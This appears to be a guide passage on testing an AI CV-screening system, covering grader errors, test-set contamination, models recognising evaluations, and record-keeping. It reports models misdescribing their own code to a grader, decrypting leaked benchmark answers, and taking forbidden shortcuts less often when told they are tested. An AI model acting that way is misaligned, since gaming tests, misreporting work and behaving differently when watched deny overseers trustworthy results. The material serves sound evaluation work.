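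Human reviewers can also be wrong about a grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes skimming cases in which a grader had marked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model as cheating. These first looked like false positives caused by bugs in the grader, but closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code and the grader was right. A rater at the CV company should likewise read the CV itself rather than rely on the screener's explanation. If the screener's summary lists a certificate as missing, the rater needs to look for it in the CV.

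### Test items that the system has seen before

A system that should fail a test can pass if the test data breaks the rule against including training samples. Suppose the screener's true error rate is 6%, but 100 of the 500 test applications were also in the training data and the screener gets all of them right. It makes 24 errors on the other 400, so its measured error rate across all 500 is 4.8%, and it passes a 5% limit that it should have failed.

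A model can also find the answers during a test. BrowseComp measures how well AI models find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), BrowseComp answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and discussions on a software site, where a model can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

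Anthropic later improved its detection method and found 11 solutions that a multi-agent version of the system had reached in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction was tiny, but it required detailed logs, because Anthropic could not have identified which problems to rerun from the final score alone.

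A company that trains its own simple classifier can check the test set against its complete list of training data, but it can't do this with a rented general-purpose model. Public collections of CVs are poor test material for such a model because its developer may well have used them in training. Recent private job applications are safer, provided the supplier doesn't use its customers' data to train updates.

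The company could also have recruiters write new applications that resemble the old ones. A much higher error rate on the new applications would suggest a leak, unless those applications are harder to assess. Some test designers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that model developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. The string helps only if developers search for it.

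### Models that recognise a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Test results can also mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently outside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as intended.

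The size of the effect is less clear. Anthropic concluded that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The complaint is reasonable, because nobody can adjust a test result without knowing whether awareness made it better or worse.

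Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot or hardly at all. In a quick experiment that peralice calls "very tentative", Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when a sentence at the start of the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

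*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The effect of these descriptions may also explain peralice's result, since the added sentence revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

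A small classifier trained only to score CVs can't recognise a test in this way. Its developers could still program it to do so, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software reduced emissions during laboratory tests. That is a reason to let outside testers vary the test conditions, but not to study the classifier's awareness.

A screener built on a general-purpose model is more likely to recognise a test, though how likely depends on what the model receives. If it scores one ordinary CV at a time, it has few clues that the CV comes from a test. If it receives two CVs together that differ only in a career break, it could infer that someone is checking for bias. The company should send such CVs separately, mixed with ordinary applications. Providers should worry more about an agent that searches the web and writes to applicants, because it has many more clues.

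The company can measure the problem by rerunning 500 live applications on the test server. If the decisions differ more than they do between two live runs, something about the test setting affects them, although the cause could be as ordinary as a different PDF reader. This comparison won't reveal behaviour that is equally bad in both settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, because each method has limits. For the CV company, the monthly re-checks of real decisions are the best safeguard, because the system wasn't being tested when it made them.

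### Whether records make a system safer

A provider could keep all these records completely and on time and still sell a bad product, because it could choose easy tests. Writing reports also takes staff time away from testing, and an inspector given 300 pages may not notice that the sample contained no nurses. Most of the activities in the framework by Buscemi and colleagues are controls, so a company could complete many of them without ever running its system.

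Buscemi and colleagues treat controls and tests as complementary, because controls let people trace a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Testers also need records to interpret their results. Without the version numbers and the earlier result, the test lead can't tell whether the extra job titles fixed the rewording problem or the second set of CVs was easier.

Records of failures can lead directly to better tests. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model, built to work for long periods, after a series of incidents. It developed tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own account. OpenAI also changed its monitoring and worked to improve the model's alignment, so the safer behaviour can't be attributed to the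 tests alone. The account also doesn't show that signatures and forms contributed.

The objection is therefore much more convincing against long records than against recording the basic facts of a test. CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft requires evidence of life-cycle processes only "to the extent necessary" for confidence that the provider carried them out as planned. Software can fill in the versions, dates and counts, so the test lead only has to write the conclusion and the next action. At ten minutes a record, 60 records a year would take ten hours.

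The company can also check whether its records are complete enough to repeat a test. Once a year, a contracted tester could choose three past tests at random and try to repeat them using only the records and stored files. If the tester can't repeat one because nobody kept the settings, the company should run that test again before relying on the result.
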